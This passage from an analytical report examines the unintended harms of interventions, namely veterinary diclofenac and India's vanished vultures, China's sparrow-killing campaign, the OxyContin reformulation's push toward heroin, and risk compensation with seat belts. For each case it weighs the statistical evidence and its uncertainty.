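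Some cardiologists think doctors overreacted to CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Many doctors switched to another class of rhythm drugs, which have serious side effects of their own. Companies then excluded people with diseased hearts from later flecainide trials, so nobody has good evidence on whether the wider restriction increases or reduces deaths.

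## India's vultures and China's sparrows

Rofecoxib and the heart rhythm drugs injured the people who took them, so clinical trials could reveal the harm. In two other cases, the harm reached people through other species. A painkiller that Indian farmers gave to cattle poisoned the vultures that ate the carcasses, and human death rates then rose. In China, a campaign to save grain by killing sparrows spared the insects they ate, and harvests fell.

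### How the vultures died

India may once have had more than 50 million vultures. Farmers left dead cattle in the open, since Hindus do not eat cows and Muslims do not eat animals that have died naturally. Vultures could reduce a cow to bones within 40 minutes. In the second half of the 1990s, their numbers fell by more than 95% (Frank and Sudarshan 2024, *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*). Counts along 70 stretches of road suggest that they fell roughly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2007.

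Early explanations for the vulture deaths were wrong. Chemistry World's *Researchers blame bird deaths on vet drug* reports that a paper attributing the deaths to pesticides was about to appear in a journal in 1999 but was not published because a virus had become the main suspected cause.

*Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) traced the decline to a painkiller given to livestock. The researchers examined 259 dead vultures and found uric acid deposits, a sign of kidney failure, on the organs of 219 (85%). Tests ruled out heavy metals, pesticides and several viruses. Because the birds lived mainly on dead livestock, the team asked 74 vets and drug sellers which livestock drugs could both damage the kidneys and be absorbed from food. Only diclofenac met both criteria. The team then found it in the kidneys of all 25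 vultures tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of 13 others.

To check that the drug was responsible, Oaks and colleagues fed meat containing diclofenac to 20 captive vultures. Thirteen died of kidney failure, including all ten that received the highest doses, while six birds fed untreated meat survived. *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) found the same combination of diclofenac residues and uric acid in a high proportion of dead and dying vultures across a much larger area of India and Nepal.

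Treating a small share of cattle with diclofenac was enough to cause the collapse. Green, Newton and colleagues (2004) estimated in *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines* that two species declined by 22–50% a year in 2000–03. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a vulture feeds on 100 carcasses a year and that 1 carcass in 200 contains a lethal dose. Its chance of surviving the year is (1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so about 39% of vultures would die each year.

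### How many people died because the vultures disappeared

Dogs and rats replaced the vultures at the carcasses. They leave flesh to rot, and they spread diseases such as rabies. Some farmers also dumped dead animals in rivers.

To estimate the effect on human deaths, Frank and Sudarshan used the timing of the drug's arrival. Doctors had prescribed diclofenac to people since the 1970s, but Indian farmers began giving it to cattle only in 1994, after a patent expired and cheap copies appeared. This timing had nothing to do with health in any particular district. Nobody had counted vultures district by district, so the researchers used maps of where the three affected species lived. They classed the two-thirds of districts that overlapped most with these ranges as vulture districts, and compared them with the rest:

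effect = change in death rate in vulture districts − change in death rate in other districts

In the 153 districts with complete records for 1988–2005, death rates in the two groups moved in parallel until 1993. A gap then opened and levelled off around 2000, when few vultures remained. Its estimated size depends on which other factors the calculation adjusts for. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

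| Districts | Allowance for other changes | Extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | Yearly changes in each of India's large regions | 1.26 (0.89 to 1.63) |
| 153 | The same, plus a steady trend in each state | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.79) |
| 150 | Any yearly change in each state | 0.40 (0.09 to 0.71) |
| 324 | Yearly changes in each region | 0.72 (0.35 to 1.09) |
| 324 | The same, plus a steady trend in each state | 0.26 (−0.03 to 0.55) |

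Frank and Sudarshan prefer the estimate in the second row, which equals 4.7% of India's normal death rate of 10.2 per 1,000. Allowing for state trends matters because states run the official registers, which missed about half of all deaths. Without this adjustment, a state that began registering deaths more thoroughly would appear to have more of them. But vulture losses also grew steadily at first, so the adjustment may remove some of the real effect. The larger sample includes nearly every district but has gaps in its records, and with state trends its result is compatible with no effect.

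Frank and Sudarshan calculate from their preferred estimate that there were 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. That total corresponds to 0.48 deaths per 1,000 among about 217 million people, presumably those living in the vulture districts. The confidence interval alone spans about 36,000 to 173,000 extra deaths a year.

All these figures depend on the assumption that death rates in the two groups of districts would have continued in parallel if the vultures had survived. But in 1991, 41% of people in the vulture districts could read, compared with 55% elsewhere. If health improved faster in the more literate districts after 1993 for some other reason, the estimate would include deaths that the loss of vultures did not cause. Frank and Sudarshan found no sign that hospitals or doctors explained the gap in death rates. Other errors would make the estimate too low,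 because the comparison districts had lost some vultures too and the registers may have missed many of the extra deaths.

Evidence on how the deaths came about is supportive but patchy. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996. In towns, faecal bacteria in water samples more than doubled in the vulture districts relative to other districts. The rise in deaths was larger in towns, where carcass dumps are close to many people. It was also larger where farmers kept more livestock, but that difference became too uncertain to interpret once the researchers allowed for yearly changes in each state. The loss of vultures probably killed tens of thousands of people a year, though the exact number is much less certain than the evidence that the birds were poisoned.

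### Comparing the harm with the drug's benefit

Frank and Sudarshan put the cost at $69.4 billion a year by valuing each death at $665,000, which is meant to reflect how much Indians would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. India has about 300 million cattle, so diclofenac would have to be worth about $230 a year per animal, sick or healthy, to break even. If the true cost were a tenth as large, the break-even value would still be $23, which is probably more than a cheap painkiller is worth. The harm-to-benefit ratio was therefore almost certainly well above 1.

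Frank and Sudarshan estimate that a national network of incinerators to dispose of dead cows in place of the vultures would cost about $768 million a year, roughly 1% of their estimate of the damage. India built almost no such incinerators. A modern one in Delhi stood idle for years because nobody brought carcasses to it.

### The ban of 2006 and the slow recovery

Kirsebom (2004) reported that diclofenac had virtually no substitute when Oaks and colleagues published their results, and that one scientist said conservationists had only months to act. India banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006. The leading alternative, meloxicam, costs about the same but takes about four hours to work in cattle, compared with 15 minutes for diclofenac.

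Many farmers therefore kept using the old drug, sometimes by buying doses meant for people, and surveys up to 2018 found rampant illegal use. The government has since banned several other painkillers that poison vultures. But Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024) reported that undercover checks still found the banned drugs widely available in Indian pharmacies.

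The ban helped. *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* reports that repeated counts along the same roads showed a slower decline after it. Recovery is harder because vultures do not breed until they are five and then lay only one or two eggs a year. Choudhary (2026), in *India's vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes*, describes a slow recovery threatened by toxic drugs and electrocution. In one tiger reserve, the count rose from 172 in early 2021 to 388 in May 2026, according to The Hitavada's *BTR* (2026), though some of those birds may have moved in from elsewhere. Nationally, vultures have disappeared from nearly 72% of their recorded nesting sites, according to Herald Goa's *Vultures disappear from 72% of nesting sites* (2026).

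### What Chinese leaders expected from killing sparrows

In 1955, while Mao Zedong was drafting a plan for agriculture, farmers told him that sparrows ate their grain. He put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes, and expected larger harvests.

Biologists objected that sparrows also eat insects that destroy crops. In spring and summer, insects can make up 70–80% of young sparrows' diet. Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned Mao that Frederick the Great had tried to eliminate sparrows in Prussia in 1744, then suffered pest outbreaks and had to import sparrows. Zhu asked for more research before any decision.

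The campaign began in earnest in 1958. Millions of people destroyed nests, shot at birds with slingshots and banged pots to keep sparrows in the air until they died of exhaustion. Officials claimed about two billion kills. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) notes that researchers distrust this number because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate, but the birds nearly vanished from China within two years.

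### Separating the sparrows from the other causes of the famine

Between 1959 and 1961, famine killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people in China. The government had also forced farmers into communes, taken too much of their grain and exported some of it. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison that Frank had used for vultures to try to isolate the effect of killing sparrows.

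The researchers scored each county by how well its climate and land suited sparrows rather than by reported kills, because officials who were zealous about killing sparrows may have been equally zealous about other destructive policies. They took harvest figures from local histories published decades later, since officials at the time had inflated the numbers. The sample covered 421 counties that grew rice and 495 that grew wheat.

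Before 1958, harvests in counties that suited sparrows did not fall relative to harvests elsewhere. They then fell behind, but recovered by 1965. A county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. These losses are net of any grain that the sparrows no longer ate.

Several checks suggest that other policies do not explain the pattern. The sparrow score was only weakly related to how well the land suited crops, and the harvest losses remained when the researchers allowed for differences between provinces in steel production, communal dining and political purges. Production of sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less damage, rose in counties with high sparrow scores while rice and wheat production fell. But the government allowed farmers to grow sweet potatoes for themselves after 1960, so hunger could also explain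 the increase. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody recorded insect numbers by county.

Frank and colleagues attribute to the campaign about 20% of China's lost harvest and 1.95 million deaths nationwide, or 6.5% of deaths during the famine. Under other assumptions, the share of the lost harvest ranges from about 13% to 26%, and the share of deaths from 1.8% to 6.7%, or roughly 550,000 to 2 million people. Their main estimate of deaths is therefore close to the top of their range.

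The estimate for deaths is also statistically weaker than the one for harvests. Averaged over 1958–61, the link between the sparrow score and death rates is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The link is clearer when the researchers split the counties into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half and find about 5 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year in the high-scoring half.

The state's grain quotas probably added to the deaths. The state took a fixed quota from each county, and it raised the quotas in sparrow counties while their harvests were falling, probably because it expected the campaign to increase yields. In this report's terms, the smaller harvest was a direct effect, and the higher quotas were a reaction effect that made the harm worse. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of sparrows would have caused all these deaths without the quotas. Their estimate of the national toll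 could also be too high, because some of the grain taken from sparrow counties may have kept people alive elsewhere.

### Why tests on cattle or sparrows could not reveal the harm

Rofecoxib's early trials were too small to show that it harmed the heart, but larger trials did. No trial of diclofenac in cattle, however large, would have revealed the vulture deaths, because the drug is safe for cattle. Oaks and colleagues needed only 26 birds to show that it kills vultures, but someone first had to think of testing it on them. Even that test would not have shown the effect on people, which appears only after vultures disappear from whole districts.

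Studying sparrows in winter would have confirmed that they eat grain. Keeping them off a few fields for one season might even have increased the harvest, because sparrows nearby would still have eaten most of the insects. The damage comes later, as insects multiply. Frank and colleagues illustrate this with the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard description of predators and prey. If x is the number of insects and y the number of predators, the insects change at the rate

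dx/dt = rx − αxy

Here r is how fast insects would multiply if nothing ate them, and α is how effectively predators catch them. The number of insects is steady when y = r/α. If a fifth of the predators die, y drops to 0.8r/α. The number of insects is unchanged at first, but it starts to grow at a rate of 0.2r. An insect population that would double every month without predators now doubles about every five months.

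The researchers ran 2,000 simulations in which 1–20% of predators disappeared, and crop damage rose by up to 40%. They had no Chinese data for setting the model's parameters, so the result shows only that losses as large as those they measured are possible.

The campaign was ultimately meant to increase the harvest, so a trial of a few years in several whole counties could have exposed the problem, but Mao launched the campaign nationwide instead.

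### How quickly each mistake was corrected

| | Veterinary diclofenac | Sparrow campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 1994 | 1958 |
| First signs of harm | 1996, fewer vultures | 1959, surges of insects |
| Scientists knew the cause | 2004 | Before it began |
| Government reversed it | 2006, with poor compliance | 1960 |
| Recovery | Slow and local by 2026 | Harvests back to earlier levels by 1965 |

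China corrected its mistake faster largely because biologists already understood it. When insects surged in 1959, biologists could explain why, and that November the Academy's party secretary sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. In March 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. The government reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though Frank and colleagues found this hard to confirm. Mao could also end a state campaign with one order, whereas ending the use of diclofenac required millions of farmers to give up a cheap drug that worked.

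A harm that kills fewer people each year can become as deadly as a sudden disaster if people are slow to correct it. At 104,000 deaths a year, the loss of the vultures would take 5 to 19 years to cause as many deaths as the sparrow campaign, depending on which estimate of the campaign's toll is right.

Chinese leaders dismissed an accurate warning, so only the people who made the decision failed to anticipate the harm. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still saying that crop yields were growing steadily. In India, nobody seems to have foreseen that diclofenac, which had been safe in people for two decades, would kill vultures. After 2004, officials knew about the danger to the birds, but the danger to people took longer to establish. In 2008 researchers roughly estimated the extra rabies deaths, and Frank and Sudarshan published their estimate 30 years after farmers began using the drug.

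## The reformulation of OxyContin

In 2010, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made its pills harder to crush. Fewer people misused them, but many of those who stopped turned to heroin. Total overdose deaths did not measurably fall over the next few years, and by 2017 they may have been much higher than they would have been with the old pills. This harm came from how people reacted to the change, whereas rofecoxib, the heart rhythm drugs and diclofenac caused harm directly.

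### What changed in August 2010

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. The pill releases oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, over 12 hours. To last that long, each pill holds 10 to 80 milligrams, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, another oxycodone pill. People who crushed an OxyContin pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. FDA officials at first believed that slow release would make the drug less attractive to misuse, as Alpert, Powell and Pacula note in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), and the original label wrongly described the drug as having a lower potential for abuse.

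The new pills contain a polymer that makes them harder and turns them into a gel when wet. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reports that Purdue stopped shipping the old version on 5 August 2010 and began shipping the new one four days later, without any public notice. The price did not change. The switch helped researchers because it changed a single feature of one drug across the whole country within days.

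When the FDA approved the new version in April 2010, it expected modest benefits. It said that people would probably snort and inject the drug less and might overdose less often, but could still misuse it by swallowing larger doses. An FDA official said the new version "may provide only an incremental advantage", Fierce Pharma reported in *FDA Approves New Formulation for OxyContin*. Purdue acknowledged that it had no evidence yet that the new pill prevented misuse or addiction, according to Pharmacy Times. None of these statements quantified the expected benefit, so there is no forecast from which to calculate a forecast ratio.

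### Comparing states by their earlier misuse

Alpert, Powell and Pacula reasoned that the new pill should have mattered most where most people had been misusing the old one. A national survey had asked people aged 12 and over whether they had used OxyContin without a prescription or only for the feeling it caused. In 2004–2009, the share who had done so in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The researchers fitted this equation:

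deaths in state s in year t = aₛ + bₜ + dₜMₛ + error

Here Mₛ is the state's earlier misuse rate, aₛ captures lasting differences between states, and bₜ captures changes that affected the whole country, such as cheaper heroin. dₜ measures how far deaths in high-misuse states diverged from deaths elsewhere in each year.

For heroin deaths, dₜ stayed close to zero until 2010, then rose in 2011 and kept rising. By 2013, a state with an OxyContin misuse rate one percentage point higher had about 2.5 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people. A full point is more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island, so one standard deviation (about 0.23 points) is a better guide. It corresponds to 0.57 extra deaths per 100,000, compared with an earlier average of 1.06. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the increase, which suggests the cause was specific to OxyContin.

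Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation accounts for up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. They got this figure by comparing the country with a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin. No such state existed, so the estimate is less secure than the comparison between real states.

The offset share, the part of the benefit that people's reactions cancelled, is harder to calculate. In the simplest analysis, each point of earlier misuse went with 2.2 more heroin deaths and 1.1 fewer deaths from other opioids, which implies an offset of 200%. After adjustment for population and economic conditions, the figures are 2.8 and 0.3, and the implied offset exceeds 900%. Neither percentage is reliable, because the fall in deaths from other opioids was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is safer to combine deaths from heroin and other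 opioids. Every estimate showed an increase in the total, but none was statistically significant, so the offset was probably around 100% or more.

### Dating the change to a month

Evans, Lieber and Power looked for the month when trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths changed. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then picked the month at which the two trends differed most clearly. This was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. Shipments of seven other opioids showed no significant downturn at that time, so a general change in how doctors prescribed opioids is an unlikely explanation.

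They also divided the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median in 2008–09, using heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. Where both had been high, heroin deaths began to climb fast enough to double in about a year and a half. Deaths from opioids and heroin combined grew slightly faster than before in those states and more slowly than before in the other three groups. The clearest contrast was between high-oxycodone states with plenty of heroin and those with little.

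Evans and colleagues say that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. Their national test supports a weaker claim, because it showed no clear break in the trend of combined deaths, which is compatible with an offset of 100% or somewhat more or less.

### Why people moved to a more dangerous drug

The new pill was less useful to people who crushed it. Some got around this by baking, freezing or soaking the pills, and others swallowed them whole. Even so, the share of Americans who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

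People who gave up OxyContin could easily buy heroin, which has similar effects. Its price, adjusted for purity and inflation, had fallen from over $3,000 a gram in 1981 to under $500 in 2012. Mexican suppliers had expanded from big cities into suburbs and rural areas, and some delivered to customers who ordered by phone.

Heroin is also more likely to kill than painkillers are. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of recreational painkiller users die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. At those rates, if 1,000 people gave up painkillers, about 1.5 fewer would die each year. But if 300 of them switched to heroin, about 1.5 would die from it each year, making the offset share 100%.

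In one survey of OxyContin users in treatment, a third had replaced it with other drugs because of the new pill, and 70% of them had chosen heroin. Only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. Nearly two-thirds of those who gave up OxyContin had therefore moved to heroin, well above the break-even share. But people in treatment are probably more dependent than most users. Among all Americans who used painkillers recreationally in the years after the change, fewer than 1% said they had ever tried heroin.

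Many people who had swallowed or snorted pills also began to inject, and shared needles spread hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver. *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America* describes rising infections in some places, especially among younger people who inject opioids and had earlier misused prescription ones. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, cite two studies, including their own with Alpert, as evidence that the new pill led to more infectious disease. The new pill was meant partly to reduce injecting, so here too people's reactions worked against its direct effect.

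### Fentanyl, cocaine and deaths up to 2017

From 2013, dealers increasingly mixed heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times stronger. Powell and Pacula extended the comparison between states to 2017 and found that the harm had grown, though it should have faded if fewer people were starting to misuse opioids. States where OxyContin misuse before the reformulation was one standard deviation higher had 4.7 extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. About 4.5 extra deaths per 100,000 involved synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, and 1.3 involved cocaine. These figures overlap because one death can involve several drugs.

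Almost all of the extra cocaine deaths also involved synthetic opioids. Either dealers were putting fentanyl into cocaine, on purpose or by accident, or users were taking both drugs. If dealers were responsible, the harm reached people who may never have taken OxyContin.

For the country as a whole, Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill added 11.6 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017, which would be about 38,000 deaths and more than double the number without it. The calculation multiplies the estimated effect of one point of misuse by the average misuse rate:

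20.4 × 0.567 ≈ 11.6

Like the 80% figure for heroin, this compares the country with a place where nobody misused OxyContin. A comparison with Illinois, the state with the least misuse, stays within the range of the data. It gives 20.4 × (0.567 − 0.26), or about 6.3 deaths per 100,000, which is still about 20,000 deaths in one year.

| Study and place | Data up to | Overdose deaths on balance | Implied offset share |
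|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and colleagues, all states | 2013 | Slightly higher, but not clearly | Around 100% or more |
| Evans and colleagues, whole country | 2014 | No clear change in trend | Around 100% |
| Evans and colleagues, high oxycodone use, little heroin | 2012 | Slower growth | Below 100% |
| Evans and colleagues, high oxycodone use, plenty of heroin | 2012 | Slightly faster growth | 100% or slightly more |
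| Powell and Pacula, all states | 2017 | Much higher | Well above 100% |

### Which steps could have been foreseen

Purdue and the FDA intended to make the pill less useful to people who crushed it. The move to heroin that followed was unintended but foreseeable. According to the American Economic Association, drug-policy experts had seen users and dealers find substitutes so often that they called it the "balloon" effect, because pressure in one place makes the problem bulge out in another. In national surveys from 2004 to mid-2010, about two-thirds of people who had recently started using heroin had used painkillers recreationally first. Someone with these figures could have predicted that some OxyContin users would switch, but not how many.

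The third step was much harder to predict, and it may have killed more people than either of the other two. People could have guessed that more customers would strengthen the illegal market, but fentanyl did not become common in heroin until about three years later, and it spread into cocaine even later.

### How much to blame on the supply of heroin and fentanyl

Wilson Compton of the National Institute on Drug Abuse and colleagues argued in 2016 that the new pill could not be the main cause of the heroin epidemic, because heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that this does not explain the sudden acceleration in 2010. Cheaper heroin does not explain the acceleration well either, because the price fell only a little between 2010 and 2012. Evans and colleagues calculate that a 1% fall in price would have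 had to raise use by more than 15% to produce the increase in deaths.

The crackdown on Florida's "pill mills" is a stronger rival explanation. These clinics sold opioids on the spot to almost anyone, including people who drove there from other states. In 2009 a quarter of all oxycodone shipments went to Florida, and the authorities then began to close the clinics. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* gives this crackdown the larger role and says only that the new OxyContin "may also have been a factor". But the most important measures took effect in the second half of 2011, after heroin deaths had begun to climb. From August 2010 to the end of 2014, heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold in states whose residents had used the Florida clinics and 3.5-fold elsewhere. Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the rise in the first group of states.

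Most of the deaths may have required both cheap heroin and the new pill. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each alone would have caused 10 extra deaths but the two together caused 100, removing either one would have prevented 90. One researcher could then correctly attribute 90% of the deaths to the pill, and another could correctly attribute 90% to the heroin supply. The results for the four groups of states fit this pattern, since the harm was greatest where both causes were present.

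The case that the new pill caused the fentanyl deaths is weaker. Heroin deaths began rising within a month of the change, but fentanyl deaths began rising in 2013, when fentanyl arrived. Anything else that brought fentanyl to high-misuse states first would produce the same result. For example, dealers in the eastern United States mostly sold white powder heroin, which is easier to mix with fentanyl than the black tar heroin common in the west. High-misuse states also had more deaths from synthetic opioids before 2010. Powell and Pacula partly answer this objection by noting that misuse rates differed greatly even between neighbouring states. Their explanation, that dealers turned to fentanyl to meet the new demand, is plausible, but fentanyl would probably have reached the American market anyway.

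### Benefits that overdose deaths may not show

The new pill may have kept some people from starting to misuse OxyContin, such as a teenager who found pills at home and could not crush them. Evans and colleagues think that the number of people misusing opioids or heroin probably fell, because painkiller misusers outnumbered heroin users by about ten to one. However, they expect the new pill to save few lives in the long run, perhaps 120 a year.

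Powell and Pacula looked for such a benefit in records of people entering drug treatment for the first time. First-time admissions for heroin rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common before the reformulation, which suggests that the new pill did not reduce the number of people becoming dependent. But this test is indirect, because people often enter treatment years after they first misuse a drug. States also differ in how fully they report admissions.

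Patients in pain kept a drug that worked as well as before. Purdue told the FDA that overdoses had fallen among patients prescribed OxyContin and no other opioid. FDA staff agreed, but said few patients took it without another opioid, according to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020).

### The FDA's review and success on a narrow target

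When the FDA approved the new pill, it required Purdue to find out whether addiction, overdose and death fell "in the community", according to Wolfe's (2020) testimony for the consumer group Public Citizen, *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*. The FDA's outside advisers considered four resulting studies in September 2020. In the most favourable study, reports of snorting or injecting OxyContin fell by up to 52% relative to other opioids among people being assessed or treated at clinics for drug problems. Calls to poison centres about OxyContin also fell, but FDA staff could not tell whether the new pill was the reason. A study of insurance records found no evidence that the new pill had changed the rate of overdoses.

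The Hospitalist reported that the advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new pill had reduced snorting and injecting. Only two thought it had reduced overall abuse of OxyContin, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. FDA staff said it was unclear whether the new pill had brought any net benefit to public health, according to Citeline's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*. The label "abuse-deterrent" may also have misled doctors. In a survey of 320 opioid prescribers, nearly half wrongly believed that such pills were less addictive or that researchers had proved they reduced misuse by swallowing, as Worst Pills, Best Pills reported in *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021).

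The reformulated pill largely worked as designed. But when someone switches from OxyContin to heroin, every statistic about OxyContin improves, because one fewer person misuses it and poison centres may receive one fewer call about it. To judge whether the change saved lives, the FDA needed to count deaths from all drugs, including illegal ones it does not regulate. In April 2013, when the FDA allowed Purdue to state on the label that the new pill should be harder to inject and less likely to be snorted, annual heroin deaths were already rising towards at least double their 2010 level.

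## Car safety rules and energy efficiency: how much people's reactions take back

People's reactions to the new OxyContin pill probably caused at least as many overdose deaths as the pill prevented. Reactions rarely offset that much of the benefit in car safety and household energy use, where researchers have measured them many times. Seat belt laws save lives, and the best studies have found no clear sign that belted drivers kill more pedestrians. People with more efficient cars and appliances use them a little more but keep most of the energy saving. Across a whole economy, however, the saving may be less than half of what engineers expect.

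### Why drivers of safer cars might take more risks

The first American car safety regulations, in 1966, required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman objected that these studies assumed people would drive as before.

In Peltzman's model, drivers choose how much "driving intensity" they want, meaning speed and thrills, and accept a higher risk of dying in return. A safety device makes added intensity less dangerous, so they choose more of it. Others call this response risk compensation. According to the theory, as Hedlund puts it in a lecture on injury prevention, we "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions.

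LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, turns the idea into a small model. A driver chooses a risk x, between 0 and 1, and gets driving intensity y in return:

y = Sx

Here S is how safe the car is. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and tries to make (1 − x)y as large as possible. Substituting Sx for y gives

S × x(1 − x)

This is largest when x is 0.5, whatever the value of S. Suppose that engineers double S from 1 to 2. If the driver kept intensity at 0.5, risk would fall from 50% to 25%. Instead the driver doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50%, so the offset share is 100%. (The risks are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.)

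The offset is complete only because of the formula chosen for the driver's tastes. A driver who values each increase in intensity less than the one before might instead maximise y − y²/2 − x/2. With S at 1, this driver again chooses an intensity of 0.5 and a risk of 50%. With S at 2, the driver raises intensity only to 0.75, and the risk falls to 37.5%. The driver has taken back half of the 25-point benefit. Economic theory therefore gives a reason to expect some offset but does not determine its size.

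### Peltzman's evidence and its critics

Peltzman compared actual road deaths with an estimate of how many there would have been without the rules. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." National figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents. His comparison between states did not show this pattern.

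The result depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and critics attacked that estimate. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which includes a reply from Peltzman, Joksch objected that some variables were arbitrary, that others were correlated with one another, and that the analysis omitted important factors. When he reconstructed the equations, they proved too unstable to predict deaths without the rules. Peltzman's account of young drivers' role also disagreed with their accident records.

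In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected to how Peltzman had grouped different kinds of deaths. The rules did not apply to motorcycles, so a rise in motorcycling could look like a rise in careless driving. When Robertson allowed for motorcycles and removed some of Peltzman's indirect measures, the same model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Robertson found no effect on pedestrian deaths.

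Peltzman has since accepted much of the criticism of his data. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stands by the theory and says the remaining debate is about how large the response is in particular cases. His colleague Randall Kroszner, in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, agrees that seat belts saved lives but says more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

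### What happened when states required seat belts

Seat belt laws provide a better test because American states introduced them at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from all 50 states and Washington, DC, for 1983–1997. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, died on the roads each year. A seat belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so belts can affect pedestrian deaths only by changing how people drive.

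A simple comparison is misleading because people are more likely to wear a seat belt where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore isolated the changes in belt use that resulted from the laws. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 points for laws that let them fine only drivers stopped for something else. The table shows how the estimated effect of a 10% increase in belt use depends on the method.

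| Method | Deaths of car occupants | Deaths of other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all states and years | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Allow for lasting differences between states | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Also use only the changes caused by laws | −1.3% | −0.4% |

The first row looks like strong evidence for Peltzman, and Cohen and Einav think earlier researchers found risk compensation because they used methods similar to the one in that row. In the last row, the effect on other road users is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

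Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added data up to 2019, by which time 21 more states had strengthened their laws. Strict laws reduced deaths among car occupants by 5–9%. Weak laws had a smaller effect, which depended on the statistical method. Most of the estimates showed no effect on other road users, but a few showed an increase. For example, three of the four estimates that gave populous states more weight linked a switch from a weak law to a strict one with more deaths outside cars. These increases are weak evidence of a reaction because they appear only under some methods, but a modest reaction remains possible.

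### Why belts save fewer lives than crash studies predict

The US government expected that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav estimated that it would save 1,500–3,000, or about 30–50% of the forecast.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that forecasts like this rely on the wrong kind of study. Laboratory tests and police crash reports suggest that belts cut deaths by 40–60%, while studies of whole states put the reduction at around 10%. The chance of dying on the road has two parts:

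chance of death = chance of a crash × chance of death in a crash

Crash reports cover only people who crashed, so they can show how well seat belts protect people in a crash but not whether belts make crashes more likely. If a belt halves the chance of death in a crash but makes its wearer 20% more likely to crash, the overall risk of death falls by 40% (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6), while crash reports show a 50% fall in deaths per crash. Laboratory tests can measure changes in driving, but participants may not drive as they would on the road because they don't risk injury or a repair bill.

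Part of the gap between 50% and 10% arises because the studies measure different things, as Maheshri and Winston partly acknowledge. Suppose that belts halve a wearer's risk and that half of all occupants wear them. Deaths are then 75% of what they would be with no belts. If belt use rises by a tenth, to 55%, deaths should fall to 72.5% of the no-belt level, a drop of only 3.3%. Cohen and Einav estimated a drop of 1.3%, about 2 percentage points smaller.

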